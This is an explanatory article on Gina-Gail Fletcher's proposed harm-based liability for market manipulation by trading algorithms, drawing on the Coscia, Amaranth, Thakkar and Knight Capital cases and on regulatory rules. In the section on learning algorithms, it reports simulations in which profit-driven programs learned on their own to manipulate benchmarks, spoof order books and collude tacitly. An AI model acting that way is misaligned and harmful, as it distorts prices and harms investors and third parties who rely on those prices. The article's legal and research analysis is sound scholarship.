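# Gina-Gail S. Fletcher's proposed liability reforms for manipulation by trading algorithms

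## Why market manipulation law struggles with trading algorithms

Trading algorithms are computer programs that decide when to buy or sell and send the orders themselves, often faster than a person could react. United States law forbids market manipulation whether or not a computer does the trading. But nearly all of its prohibitions depend on the trader's state of mind, and legally a program has none. Rauterberg (2025) observes in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* that regulators and legal scholars have worried about this mismatch for years.

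Gina-Gail S. Fletcher is a law professor at Duke University who studies market manipulation. She sits on the investor advisory committee of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, according to the Fuqua School of Business' page *Gina-Gail Fletcher*. In *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation*, Fletcher (2021) concludes that existing law is less and less effective at deterring people from manipulating markets through algorithms.

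### Three kinds of misconduct

Market manipulation is trading or other conduct that the law forbids because it distorts prices or misleads other traders. An old-fashioned example is a shareholder who spreads a false takeover rumour and sells shares as the price rises.

Spoofers manipulate prices using only orders, which they plan to cancel before anyone fills them. Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, gives the example of a trader who wants to buy corn futures (contracts for corn at a fixed price on a later date) at $3.00 a bushel when the market price is $3.05. The trader offers large quantities for sale at $3.04, then $3.03, and so on. Other traders see what looks like a large increase in supply, and the price drops. Once he has bought at $3.00, he cancels the large sell orders within milliseconds. He would have lost heavily if anyone had filled them.

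Open-market manipulation is awkward for lawyers because it involves no false statements or sham trades, and each trade looks lawful by itself. For example, a trader might hold a contract that pays out according to a share's closing price. He buys the shares heavily in the last few minutes of the day to push up the close, losing a little on the shares but making much more on the contract. Traders call this marking the close. The CAIA, an association of investment analysts, describes a case of this type against the hedge fund Amaranth, in which the defendants sold 99% of an accumulated position in the last four minutes of a closing window.

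### What the law requires

Two federal statutes are the main laws against market manipulation. The SEC enforces the Securities Exchange Act, which covers shares and other securities, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures and other derivatives. Scienter is the legal term for the guilty state of mind that a claim requires.

| Provision | What it forbids | State of mind |
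|---|---|---|
| Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of trades that creates active trading in a security or moves its price | The purpose of inducing others to buy or sell |
| Securities Exchange Act, section 10(b), with SEC Rule 10b-5 | Manipulative or deceptive devices in securities trading | Intent to deceive or manipulate; federal appeals courts also accept recklessness |
| Commodity Exchange Act, price manipulation | Causing an artificial price | Specific intent to cause it |
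| Commodity Exchange Act, fraud-based manipulation | Manipulative or deceptive devices in the markets the CFTC polices | At least recklessness |
| Commodity Exchange Act, anti-spoofing provision (2010) | Bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution | Intent to cancel at the moment of placing the order; recklessness is too little |

This description of the Commodity Exchange Act's standards follows *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?* (Scopino 2016), which a CFTC lawyer wrote in his personal capacity. Specific intent is the hardest element to prove. The CFTC must show that the trader's conscious object was a price that did not reflect legitimate supply and demand, not just that he meant to make the trades. According to Milbank's *The Law Surrounding Spoofing in the Derivatives and Securities Markets*, the government must also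 prove that the accused could influence market prices, that an artificial price existed, and that the accused caused it. One scholar called price manipulation an "unprosecutable crime" in 1991, long before learning software could have been responsible for it.

Recklessness is extreme disregard of an obvious risk, which goes beyond ordinary carelessness. It does not require proof that the trader knew of the danger, only that it was so plain that he must have been aware of it.

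Scopino finds only one ban on manipulative or disruptive futures trading that does not require a guilty mind. It forbids buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid, but it does not apply on exchanges that match orders automatically, as nearly all now do.

### Why intent does the separating

Legislators relied on intent because manipulative orders often look the same as lawful ones. Michael Coscia, the trader in the case that Judge Ripple decided, pointed out that high-frequency traders (firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second) cancel 98% of their orders. A law against cancelling orders would shut down most of the market. Many lawful orders even have cancellation built in, such as the fill-or-kill order, which is cancelled unless someone fills it at once and in full. The court answered that a person who sends a fill-or-kill order wants a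 trade and cancels only if a later condition fails, whereas a spoofer never wants the trade.

Intent matters even more in open-market manipulation, because it may be the only thing that separates manipulation from legitimate trading. The SEC and the CFTC maintain that a genuine trade is manipulative if the trader had a manipulative purpose. Practitioners have mocked this position. A 2019 article in the Futures and Derivatives Law Report compares the regulators to Hamlet, for whom thinking makes a thing good or bad. *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, by Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, describes a sharp split among the federal appeals courts over whether trading alone can ever be illegal manipulation.

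In November 2018, the CFTC lost its case against the trader Don Wilson and his firm DRW. Fletcher (2019) recounts in *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* that the court rejected the CFTC's theory that intent could establish liability without proof that the trading had produced an artificial price. Liability for this kind of conduct therefore requires intent, but intent alone may not be enough.

### Preset and learning algorithms

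In *The Future of AI Accountability in the Financial Markets*, Fletcher and Le (2022) write that algorithmic trading at times accounts for 60 percent or more of all trading. The programs that do this trading differ in a way that matters for proving manipulation.

Some trading algorithms follow preset rules. A person chooses the strategy and writes the rules, and the program carries them out quickly. Preset rules can still go badly wrong. In the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, major US share indices fell more than 5% in minutes and recovered almost as fast. Investigators from the SEC and the CFTC traced it to one seller's program, which had to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace of selling by recent trading volume, regardless of price or time, so it kept selling as prices collapsed. But anyone who read its rules could see what the program would do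 and roughly what its owner wanted.

The programmer gives a learning algorithm a goal, such as profit, and the algorithm uses data or trial and error to build its own model of how to reach it. Scopino mentions an early example, Star, a stock-picking program at the investment firm Rebellion that learned its own strategies and kept adjusting them. The programmer often cannot say how such a program arrived at a given order. Fletcher and Le call this the black box problem and say it makes a programmer's intent or recklessness hard to prove under the securities laws.

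### How prosecutors proved intent in *Coscia*

Coscia's programs were preset, and his case shows how much evidence a prosecutor can find in such a program. In 2011 he hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to build two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader. Judge Ripple's opinion describes one round of trading in copper futures. The program offered five contracts for sale at 32755 (in the exchange's units), a little above the market. It then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and the apparent demand drew the price up until the five contracts sold. Next it did the reverse: it bid for five contracts at 32750, offered 184 for sale at falling prices, bought its five and cancelled the sell orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second and earned the smallest price step the market allows. Coscia made $1.4 million from ten weeks of this trading.

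The records showed that Coscia had cancelled the large orders. The jury had to decide whether he had intended to cancel them when he placed them. He said the orders were real and that anyone could have traded against them, and others could in fact do so until he cancelled them.

The trading record was one of two bodies of evidence that defeated Michael Coscia. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of his small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, against 65% of the large orders of other high-frequency traders. His average order was about sixteen times the size of his average trade, while for other participants the ratio was between 0.91 and 2.64. An exchange official testified that Coscia was the only trader they had looked at whose large and small orders had completely different cancellation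 rates.

The other evidence came from the program's design. Park testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a "decoy" and "pump" the market. The program cancelled the large orders after a set time (usually milliseconds), as soon as anyone filled part of one, or once the small orders had gone through. Together, those rules left the large orders almost no way to trade. The jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, the trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in 2017.

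Suppose a learning algorithm had produced the same record. Its owner told it to make money in copper futures, and by trial and error it learned to place large orders, wait for the price to move and withdraw them. The fill rates and sub-second orders would still show what the program did, but the evidence that connected the pattern to a person would be gone. Nobody would have written the three cancellation rules, and no programmer could testify that a client had asked for a decoy. When the CFTC asked Coscia why his program pulled the large orders and left the small ones alone, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." That was a weak answer from him, but the owner of a learning algorithm could truthfully say something very similar.

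The prosecutor would still have some evidence. Firms keep test results and internal messages, and somebody chose the goal that the program pursued. If the owner watched it cancel more than 99.9% of its large orders for ten weeks and let it keep running, a claim of recklessness looks plausible. Recklessness is enough for fraud-based manipulation, but spoofing and price manipulation require intent. Courts sometimes presume that people intend the natural consequences of their acts, but the presumption is weakest when the person could not have predicted those consequences.

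### Fletcher's deterrence argument

Manipulation undermines markets, and Fletcher argues that algorithmic manipulation also raises the risk of wider market failures. She therefore holds that the law should deter it as well as punish it afterwards.

Deterrence needs certainty of punishment. The standard economic model of crime, which goes back to Gary Becker, makes the reasoning concrete. A would-be manipulator who cares only about money holds back if

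*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability of punishment, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain. For a gain of $1.4 million, a one-in-two chance of punishment deters if the penalty is above $2.8 million. At one in a hundred the penalty has to exceed $140 million. And *p* is itself a product: the chance that a regulator notices the scheme, times the chance that it can then prove its case. Better market surveillance helps with the first factor and does little for the second.

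An algorithm cannot legally form scienter, the required mental state, because the law treats only human beings and business entities as persons. Suing the company does not solve this problem, since a company acts through its people. According to Scopino, some specific human or humans must have the required mental state.

Fletcher argues that it can be nearly impossible to determine the intent of the people behind the program in all but the most egregious cases. *Coscia* is a good example of the exception, because Coscia had described the scheme to a man who later testified.

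If trading through an algorithm lowers the chance of punishment without reducing the gain, the law gives wrongdoers a reason to use algorithms to hide their misconduct. Fletcher would therefore drop the scienter requirement and base liability on the harm that the algorithm does to the market. She doubts that transparency about how algorithms work, the remedy many others favour, would be enough.

The first three steps are fairly well supported. The fourth predicts behaviour and assumes that a manipulator can steer a learning algorithm towards manipulation without leaving evidence. That may be difficult, because someone who wants a program that spoofs has to choose its goal, test it and keep the version that works, and each of those choices can leave records. The incentive is probably real, but its size depends on how well investigators can reconstruct a program's training.

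The argument also covers two different kinds of people. One uses an algorithm to conceal deliberate market manipulation. He has the scienter that the law requires, and the only difficulty is proving it. The other deploys a program to make an honest profit, but the program arrives at manipulation by itself, so there is no scienter to prove. Scopino concludes that claims requiring scienter do not apply when the people who built and ran a program neither intended the improper trading nor recklessly disregarded the risk of it.

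Only the first person has misdeeds to hide. The threat of liability could at most make the second more careful about what he builds and how closely he watches it. How many people are in his position depends on how readily learning algorithms discover manipulation on their own, which researchers have begun to test in experiments.

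## Fletcher's proposal to judge algorithms by the harm they cause

Fletcher developed her harm-based test before she turned to algorithms. Her article *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* (Duke Law Journal, 2018) covers open-market manipulation by any trader. In it, she argues against the regulators' position that a manipulative purpose is enough to make a genuine trade unlawful. Under that position, only one of two people who make identical trades may be breaking the law, and nobody has to explain how the trades hurt the market. Fletcher would treat open-market trades as manipulative only when they impede the market's efficiency and undermine its integrity.

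Fletcher defines efficiency as the market's ability to arrive at an accurate price. Three conditions suggest that a trader has interfered with it: one trader dominates the market, prices swing sharply, or the market becomes illiquid, meaning others struggle to trade without moving the price. Any of these may point to manipulation, but Fletcher treats them only as reasons for a regulator to investigate or run a statistical analysis.

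Integrity means fairness, which Fletcher defines as the absence of unjust wealth transfers. Traders may profit at each other's expense, but they may not use their own trades to create conditions that "improperly" reduce the other side's chance of success. The test depends heavily on what counts as improper, since every successful trader reduces someone's chances, and courts have usually relied on intent to decide this. It is also a little unclear whether liability requires both harms. Fletcher usually joins them with "and", but she also calls harm to integrity a separate basis for liability.

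### Amaranth's selling at the close

Fletcher's best illustration is the hedge fund Amaranth. In February and April 2006, it built up a large position in natural gas futures on the New York Mercantile Exchange. It also held swaps, private contracts that would pay more if the exchange's closing price was low. On the last day of trading, it flooded the market with offers to sell and sold nearly all of its futures in the last four minutes of the closing window.

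Amaranth could not take delivery of physical gas, so it had to sell its futures at some point that day, before they expired. That innocent reason for selling does not explain why it waited until the last few minutes.

The CFTC had text messages from Amaranth's trader, Brian Hunter, as evidence of his intent. CAIA reports that Fletcher approves of the case because the agency and the court also considered what harm the selling had done. In her terms, Amaranth harmed efficiency by briefly dominating the market and producing a price that did not reflect supply and demand. It harmed integrity because the parties on the other side of its swaps then had to settle at that price. The distortion lasted only minutes, but it still mattered because trading in those minutes set the price for the swaps.

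Amaranth, however, is an easy case for a harm-based test. The selling took place in a short window with a known purpose, and Hunter's messages helped explain the timing. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well a court would do with only the trading record.

Fletcher objects to judging traders by their intent for reasons besides the difficulty of proving it. Sophisticated traders can usually come up with an innocent explanation afterwards. An intent test also makes people liable for schemes that failed and hurt nobody, and she thinks pursuing these cases wastes resources and can disturb the market. In her view, the law should not intervene against a strategy that is sure to lose money.

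### Dropping intent for algorithms

In 2018 Fletcher wanted courts to weigh harm together with the trader's intent. This would have narrowed liability, because regulators would have had to prove harm as well as intent. Her 2021 proposal for algorithms would widen liability. If a firm deploys a learning algorithm to make an honest profit, and the algorithm learns that marking the close is profitable, the firm could be liable under the 2021 proposal. It would not be liable under the 2018 test, because nobody intended the manipulation.

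In the abstract of *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation*, Fletcher urges lawmakers to drop the scienter requirement and "focus on the resulting harm of the algorithm on the market". The abstract does not specify what counts as harm, who must prove it, whether the deployer must have been at fault in some other way, whether the rule covers criminal cases, or what sanction follows. Her later article with Le restates the problem with intent but does not spell out the harm-based test either. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* lists a similar change among its options for European law.

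The 2018 definitions of efficiency and integrity are the natural way to define "harm". The other gaps are harder to fill, and how they are filled would change the proposal a great deal. A regulator that must prove harm still has a difficult case to make, but if the firm must disprove it, anyone who traded heavily during a price swing could face a claim. American courts generally presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind, so liability without intent fits civil enforcement much better than prosecution. The penalties would then be fines, repayment of profits or trading bans, and Fletcher's deterrence argument depends on their being large enough.

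### Do learning algorithms discover manipulation?

Dropping the intent requirement matters most if programs do learn to manipulate markets without anyone wanting them to. Rauterberg, whose main collaborators on algorithmic trading are Michael Barr, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman, describes experiments he ran with co-authors on this question. They built a simulated stock market and put a learning algorithm in it that could trade shares and held a contract. The contract's value depended on a benchmark, a reference price calculated from trades in the market. A real example of such a contract is an agreement to sell a block of shares to an acquirer at the closing price on a certain day.

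Their benchmark was the volume-weighted average price: the total money paid for the shares divided by the number of shares traded. Some invented numbers show why a trader might want to distort it. Suppose other people trade 900 shares at $10.00, and the manipulator buys 100 shares at $10.50. The average is now

(900 × $10.00 + 100 × $10.50) / 1,000 = $10.05

The manipulator has overpaid by $50. If he holds a contract to sell 10,000 shares at the average price, he gains five cents on each, or $500, for a net profit of $450.

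The researchers trained their algorithms by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The reward was profit, and nothing in the design told the program to move prices. They used two different methods. One, a deep Q-network, chooses from a fixed menu of actions. It uses a neural network to estimate the value *Q* of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and training pushes the estimates towards

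*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the situation that follows, the maximum is over the next actions *a*′, and *γ* is a number, usually just below one, that discounts later rewards. An algorithm using this formula can learn to take a loss now for a larger gain later. An overpriced purchase has a negative *r*, but its total value is positive if it leads to a large enough payoff on the contract.

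The other method, deep deterministic policy gradient, can choose any action in a continuous range. One part of the program, the actor, selects the action. Another part, the critic, estimates the action's value, which guides the actor's next choices.

Programs trained by each method learned to trade heavily at a loss, shift the benchmark and make more on the contract than they had lost. Rauterberg thinks a person who did this on purpose would plausibly have committed unlawful manipulation. He counts the results as two separate proofs that it can happen, since the researchers trained the programs independently.

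The experiments also found that the other traders in the simulated market were better off in total when the algorithm manipulated the benchmark, because it lost money to them. The losers were mostly third parties whose investments depended on the benchmark. A test that counted only harm to people trading in the market would therefore treat this manipulation as a benefit. Fletcher's 2018 definition of efficiency avoids that result because it counts a distorted price as harm no matter who gains from it. Her definition of integrity is less helpful because it concerns a trader's counterparties, and many people who rely on a benchmark have never dealt with the manipulator. The finding also matters for detection, since other traders have little reason to report someone who is losing money to them.

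Takanobu Mizuta reached a similar result with a different method in *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (2020). He used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best of a set of candidate strategies, then combines and alters them. He trained it in an artificial market without building in any aim of manipulation, and it found manipulation to be the best strategy.

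Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel García-Arenas studied orders instead of completed trades in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023). They examined a market maker, a trader who continuously offers to buy and sell and earns the difference between the two prices. They worked out when its learning algorithm would place orders on one side of the market to help fill its orders on the other. The algorithm did so more often when the market maker was more willing to risk holding a large stock of shares. Using order data from the Nasdaq exchange, they found that conditions in real markets were suitable for learning this behaviour.

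Collusion is a related problem. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), simulated several learning algorithms that traded with private information about an asset. The algorithms kept their profits above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating, and prices became less efficient.

These studies make it hard to dismiss the problem as speculation. In Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026), four of the firm's lawyers cite research of this kind when they discuss the difficulty of proving intent. But a simulation can only show that something is possible, not how often it happens on a real exchange, where other traders adapt, a failed experiment costs real money, and compliance staff may be watching.

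Two features of the training especially affect whether a program learns to manipulate prices. The first is whether the reward includes the profit on the contract, as it did in the benchmark experiments. Without that profit in its reward, a program has no reason to lose money on its trades to raise the contract's value, so a firm could remove this incentive by leaving the profit out. The second is whether the program's orders affect prices while it is learning. If a firm trains it only by replaying historical prices, its orders change nothing and it cannot learn that moving the price is profitable. It could still learn this from a more realistic simulator or from live trading. The Nasdaq comparison somewhat strengthens the link between the simulations and real markets by showing that the conditions for manipulation exist, but it does not identify an algorithm manipulating prices.

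### Large lawful trades also move prices

The most obvious problem with a test based on effects is that ordinary trading has effects. Suppose a share is worth either $99 or $101, with equal probability. A fraction *μ* of traders know which, and the rest buy or sell at random for reasons of their own. A market maker who receives an order to buy cannot tell who sent it. But informed traders buy only when the share is worth $101, so the order is a small piece of good news. The expected value of the share, given that someone wants to buy it, is

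$100 + *μ* × $1

If a fifth of traders are informed, the market maker has to charge buyers $100.20 and pay sellers $99.80 to break even. Purchases therefore raise prices and sales lower them, even when no one is manipulating the market. If trades did not move prices, prices would never reflect what traders know.

This is a standard model of how market makers set prices, and Fox and colleagues apply this kind of economics to manipulation by asking whether a trading strategy makes prices less accurate or makes trading more expensive for others. An informed purchase moves the price towards the share's real value, whereas a manipulator's purchase moves it just as far but contains no information, so it makes the price less accurate.

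Many innocent trades also contain no information. A pension fund, for example, may sell shares because it needs cash. The seller in the 2010 Flash Crash was hedging, or protecting itself against losses on investments it already held, but its program helped set off extreme volatility and a collapse in liquidity, which are two of Fletcher's three warning signs. Her 2018 test would have protected the seller because it had no manipulative intent, but a test based only on harm makes its conduct look worse than Amaranth's.

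The best reply is to look at how the trader stood to profit, which a court can do without determining what the trader intended. Fox and colleagues treat manipulation by someone with an outside interest in the price as a separate category. A court could ask whether the trades lost money on their own and whether the price change earned the trader more on another position than they lost. Amaranth meets this test, as do the algorithms in the benchmark experiments. The Flash Crash seller does not, because the falling price only reduced what it received for its remaining sales. Fox, Lawrence Glosten and Sue Guan (2024) argue that economic analysis gives courts good reasons to extend the statutory ban to the manipulative strategies they study.

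This narrower test would still give wrong results. A bank that has promised to deliver shares at the closing price will often buy near the close simply to avoid risk, which will raise that price. Investigators would have to work out whether it bought more than it needed. The test would also miss spoofing, where the profit comes from the trades themselves. A pattern of cancellations like the one in *Coscia* is better evidence of spoofing.

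### Measuring harm and tracing it to one algorithm

Showing that a price was distorted requires estimating what it would have been otherwise. The CFTC's case against DRW failed on this point, so removing the intent requirement would not have saved it. Fletcher expects that attention to harm would help regulators win, because judges want to see evidence of harm. That is plausible where the harm is clear, but in other cases her proposal could replace one element that is hard to prove with another, and might not make punishment any more likely.

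A harm-based test is especially hard to apply to small distortions. No single round of Coscia's copper trading did noticeable damage to the market, so a regulator would need to add up the effects of thousands of rounds. The test would also excuse a spoofer whose scheme failed, a result Fletcher accepts for open-market manipulation. This would weaken deterrence, because a would-be manipulator who faces no penalty for a failed attempt can try again.

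Causation is even harder to establish when many programs respond to each other. Fletcher has noted that high-frequency traders can magnify another trader's manipulation because their programs look for momentum and follow it. Fletcher and Le describe two ways that learning algorithms may herd: similar programs reading similar data may reach the same conclusion, and dissimilar programs may use each other's decisions in making their own without checking whether those decisions were sound. If one algorithm pushes a price down by 1% and others push it down another 4%, it is unclear how much of the fall the first algorithm's deployer is responsible for. The collusion experiments have no initiating algorithm to hold responsible.

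Regulators have some ways to answer this. Exchange records show who sent each order and when, often to a small fraction of a second. Economists can compare the price before, during and after the trading to see whether it bounced back. They can also simulate the market with and without the suspect algorithm. Rauterberg values simulation partly because it can include other traders' responses to a manipulator, which economists cannot isolate in historical data. But the defendant's experts would contest the model's assumptions. The evidence will be strongest for manipulation of a benchmark, where the window is short and the loss can be calculated from the contracts, and weakest for a general crash, the harm that worries Fletcher most.

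### The risk to liquidity

Liability without intent could also discourage useful trading. Fletcher and Le acknowledge that AI trading has made markets more liquid and cheaper to use, particularly for small investors. Market makers provide much of that liquidity on thin margins. In the example above, the market maker bought at $99.80 and sold at $100.20, just enough to cover its losses to informed traders. If it also expects to pay an average of five cents per trade in liability, it has to quote $99.75 and $100.25. This widens the gap from 40 cents to 50 and raises costs for ordinary investors.

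A firm might also leave the market when prices become volatile, since its trades are most likely to look harmful then. That would make the market less liquid when traders most need liquidity. Yadav adds in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* that a small error can cause losses too large for any single firm to pay.

But manipulation also costs market makers money. Spoofers profit by tricking them into quoting the wrong price, so a rule that deterred spoofing would let honest firms quote narrower spreads. The argument is weaker for benchmark manipulation, where the other traders may gain. It also depends on courts being able to tell spoofers from market makers, since both cancel most of their orders.

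Lawmakers could reduce the danger by keeping penalties modest and protecting careful firms. The FAIRR Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023, would remove the scienter requirement for people who deploy AI but excuse those who took reasonable steps to prevent the violation. A market maker that tested its program and monitored it properly would have a defence even if the program did harm. This is probably the best answer to the worry about liquidity, but it gives up liability for harm alone, because the court would have to examine what people did while building and running the algorithm.

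## Making people and firms answer for an algorithm's design and supervision

A defence for careful firms works only if someone has decided what care involves and who is responsible for it. Fletcher and Le address both questions. They use "AI accountability" to mean holding accountable the people who develop AI or the firms that deploy it, noting that a program can no more be held accountable than a telephone can. Their article covers lending and bank risk models as well as trading, but it considers only what regulators can do, not lawsuits by third parties.

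### A named person for each algorithm

Fletcher and Le first recommend making specific people responsible for each AI system. They draw on guidance for banks, under which every model has an owner who is ultimately accountable for how the bank develops and uses it. Someone must also validate the model and approve changes to it. They call this keeping humans in the loop, meaning that a person answers for the system as a whole. The phrase often means that a person approves each decision, but that is impossible for a program that trades in fractions of a second. Buckley, Arner and Zetzsche (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, also treat human responsibility as central to the black box problem.

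The brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, already has a lighter version of this. Under its rule *1220. Registration Categories*, anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an equity trading algorithm must register as a securities trader and pass the Series 57 exam. So must anyone who supervises or directs that work day to day. FINRA proposed the requirement because it worried that some people who designed trading algorithms knew too little about securities rules, and it wanted them to be "trained, educated and accountable".

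When the SEC (2016) approved the rule, it explained that if a head trader describes a strategy to a lead developer, whose team then writes the program, both the trader and the lead developer must register. Junior developers on the team do not have to. The aim is to have at least one registered person who understands both the strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the program will comply with the law.

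Fletcher and Le would go further and give this person "ultimate responsibility" for the algorithm's failings, even without deliberate misconduct. They expect traders to triple-check their work as a result. They do not say what the penalty would be, which person would answer when a firm has registered several, or whether a developer who took every reasonable precaution would still be liable. The last omission matters most, because a developer who is liable for every failing, however careful he was, can protect himself only by refusing the job.

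The existing rule also fits preset programs better than learning ones. A "significant modification" generally means a change to the code that affects the strategy's logic, such as switching to a different benchmark, but generally not switching data suppliers. But a learning algorithm can change its strategy overnight by retraining on new data, including data from a new supplier, without anyone changing the code. FINRA would have to treat retraining as a significant modification for the named person's duties to cover these changes.

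The rule also covers only shares and convertible debt, and only people who work for FINRA's member firms. Coscia and Amaranth both traded futures, so even the stronger version would not have applied to them.

### Data, source code and licences

Fletcher and Le want regulators to check the data that firms use to design and test their algorithms. An algorithm trained on calm markets may misjudge a crisis, and flawed data may lead it to underestimate the risk of rare disasters. These checks protect well against malfunctions but less well against manipulation. The simulated traders that learned to distort a benchmark did so because it was profitable, not because their data was flawed.

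They also argue that checking data is "an empty exercise" unless the regulator can see how the program uses it, so the regulator needs access to the source code. They add that access is not enough, because code is hard to read, even simple mistakes in it are easy to miss, and reading it does not show how a program will interact with a live market.

A regulator would learn less from the code of a learning algorithm than from the code of Coscia's program, which contained the three rules for cancelling large orders. A learning algorithm's strategy is in thousands or millions of numbers adjusted during training. The regulator could still learn from the code whether the reward includes profits on other contracts and whether the program's own orders moved prices during training. To find out what the program had learned, the regulator would have to run it in a simulated market and watch how it trades.

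Their example of a firm sharing its code comes from lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told the lender Upstart that it did not currently intend to take action over the company's use of unconventional data to judge borrowers. In return, Upstart had to supply the source code for its risk model, test the model for discriminatory effects, report the results and notify the bureau before making significant changes. A trading firm has less to gain from such an arrangement and more to lose, since a rival that learned its strategy could trade against it.

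Licensing is the most demanding tool Fletcher and Le discuss. As with drugs, a firm would apply for approval and describe what its AI does, how it protects clients, how much capital backs it and what happens if it fails. Fletcher and Le call this promising but admit that it would be costly and could stifle innovation, partly because updates might need fresh approval. The need to reapprove updates is close to a fatal objection for an algorithm that keeps learning, unless the licence covers the limits on the program's behaviour rather than a particular version of it.

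Fletcher would use self-regulation sparingly, because it depends on industry insiders putting the public's interest above their own. This is in some tension with the main proposal, which FINRA, a self-regulatory body, would carry out. The two are compatible as long as the SEC keeps control, and the SEC did have to approve the registration rule. But the proposal relies on an industry body to impose a liability that its members would dislike.

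### The fight over source code at the CFTC

The CFTC tried and failed to get access to trading firms' source code. Its proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), published in late 2015, would have required certain trading firms to register, test their algorithms, put limits on their orders and keep a repository of source code that the government could inspect without a subpoena. Fletcher and Le cite an objection, printed with the proposal, that it "dramatically lowers the bar" for the government to obtain code. Firms regarded the code as their most valuable secret and doubted that the agency could keep it safe.

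In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise that required a subpoena or a special request from the commission. Opponents were not satisfied. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who had attacked the provision, became head of the agency in 2017, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020.

Fletcher and Le say the source code provision arguably doomed the rule. The change of leadership makes it hard to be sure, but the episode suggests their own plan could fail for a similar reason. The withdrawal also eliminated the testing requirements and order limits, which would probably have done more than the repository to prevent accidents.

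In December 2020 the CFTC instead adopted three "risk principles", which require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate market disruptions, to maintain risk controls, and to notify the agency of significant disruptions. Commissioner Rostin Behnam dissented, and Fletcher and Le repeat the criticism that the principles mostly restated what exchanges already did. They see some value in flexible principles but warn that a regime consisting only of principles can be so vague that it "ultimately regulates nothing".

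### Can Fletcher doubt transparency and still want the code?

Fletcher doubted that transparency would be enough. A year later, she and Le called access to source code necessary. She then returned to the subject in a handbook chapter, *The Limits of Transparency* (Fletcher 2025).

Fletcher's 2021 and 2022 positions are consistent, because she objected in 2021 to relying *primarily* on transparency, and the 2022 article says that code access is insufficient by itself. The two reforms are also complementary, since inspection can catch a dangerous program before it trades, while liability for harm applies afterwards and gives firms a reason to check their own programs. A regulator with a harm-based test could in principle win its case without examining the program's code.

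"Necessary" is still probably too strong a word for code disclosure. Other kinds of disclosure may be more useful and meet less resistance. An opinion piece published by Advisor Perspectives in July 2026 describes transparency as essential, but the disclosures it proposes cover an AI agent's objectives, testing and trading limits. For a learning algorithm, this information is closer than code to what an investigator needs.

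### The programmer Jitesh Thakkar

Existing law can reach a programmer who knowingly helps a manipulator, but the prosecution of Jitesh Thakkar shows how hard that is. Thakkar, who ran a software company near Chicago, built a custom program for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. One of its functions kept Sarao's orders at the back of the queue at their price, where other traders were least likely to fill them.

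Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing. At his 2019 trial, the judge acquitted him of conspiracy before the case reached the jury. The jurors could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them.

Although the prosecutors had a human spoofer who had confessed and a program with a suspicious feature, they still had to prove what Thakkar knew about his customer's plans. Coscia's programmer was a witness rather than a defendant, and his testimony was useful because it revealed Coscia's intent. The supplier of a learning algorithm might know even less than Thakkar, since he may sell a general tool that learns to spoof only after the customer starts using it.

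Fletcher and Le's stronger version of the FINRA rule would not have changed the result in Thakkar's case, because he was an outside supplier to a futures trader and the rule covers neither outside suppliers nor futures.

### Knight Capital and liability for poor controls

The SEC had a much easier case against Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. It relied on its market access rule, adopted in November 2010, which requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. These must include controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits, and controls designed to ensure compliance with all regulatory requirements. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

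The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes errors in how Knight maintained and updated its program for routing orders. The program still contained Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete and did not retest the function. In July 2012 it began installing new code that reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. The code was meant to go on eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked his work.

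On August 1, customers' orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which no longer stopped once an order was filled. From 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders in 45 minutes and bought or sold more than 397 million shares. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. The firm lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails with the words "Power Peg disabled", but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

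The SEC fined Knight $12 million and made it hire an independent consultant. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to Courthouse News, this was the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. The SEC did not need to show that anyone at Knight intended to move prices, because the violation was the lack of adequate controls. Knight had not required a second technician to review the installation, and no automatic limit stopped the program when its positions grew. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block an order.

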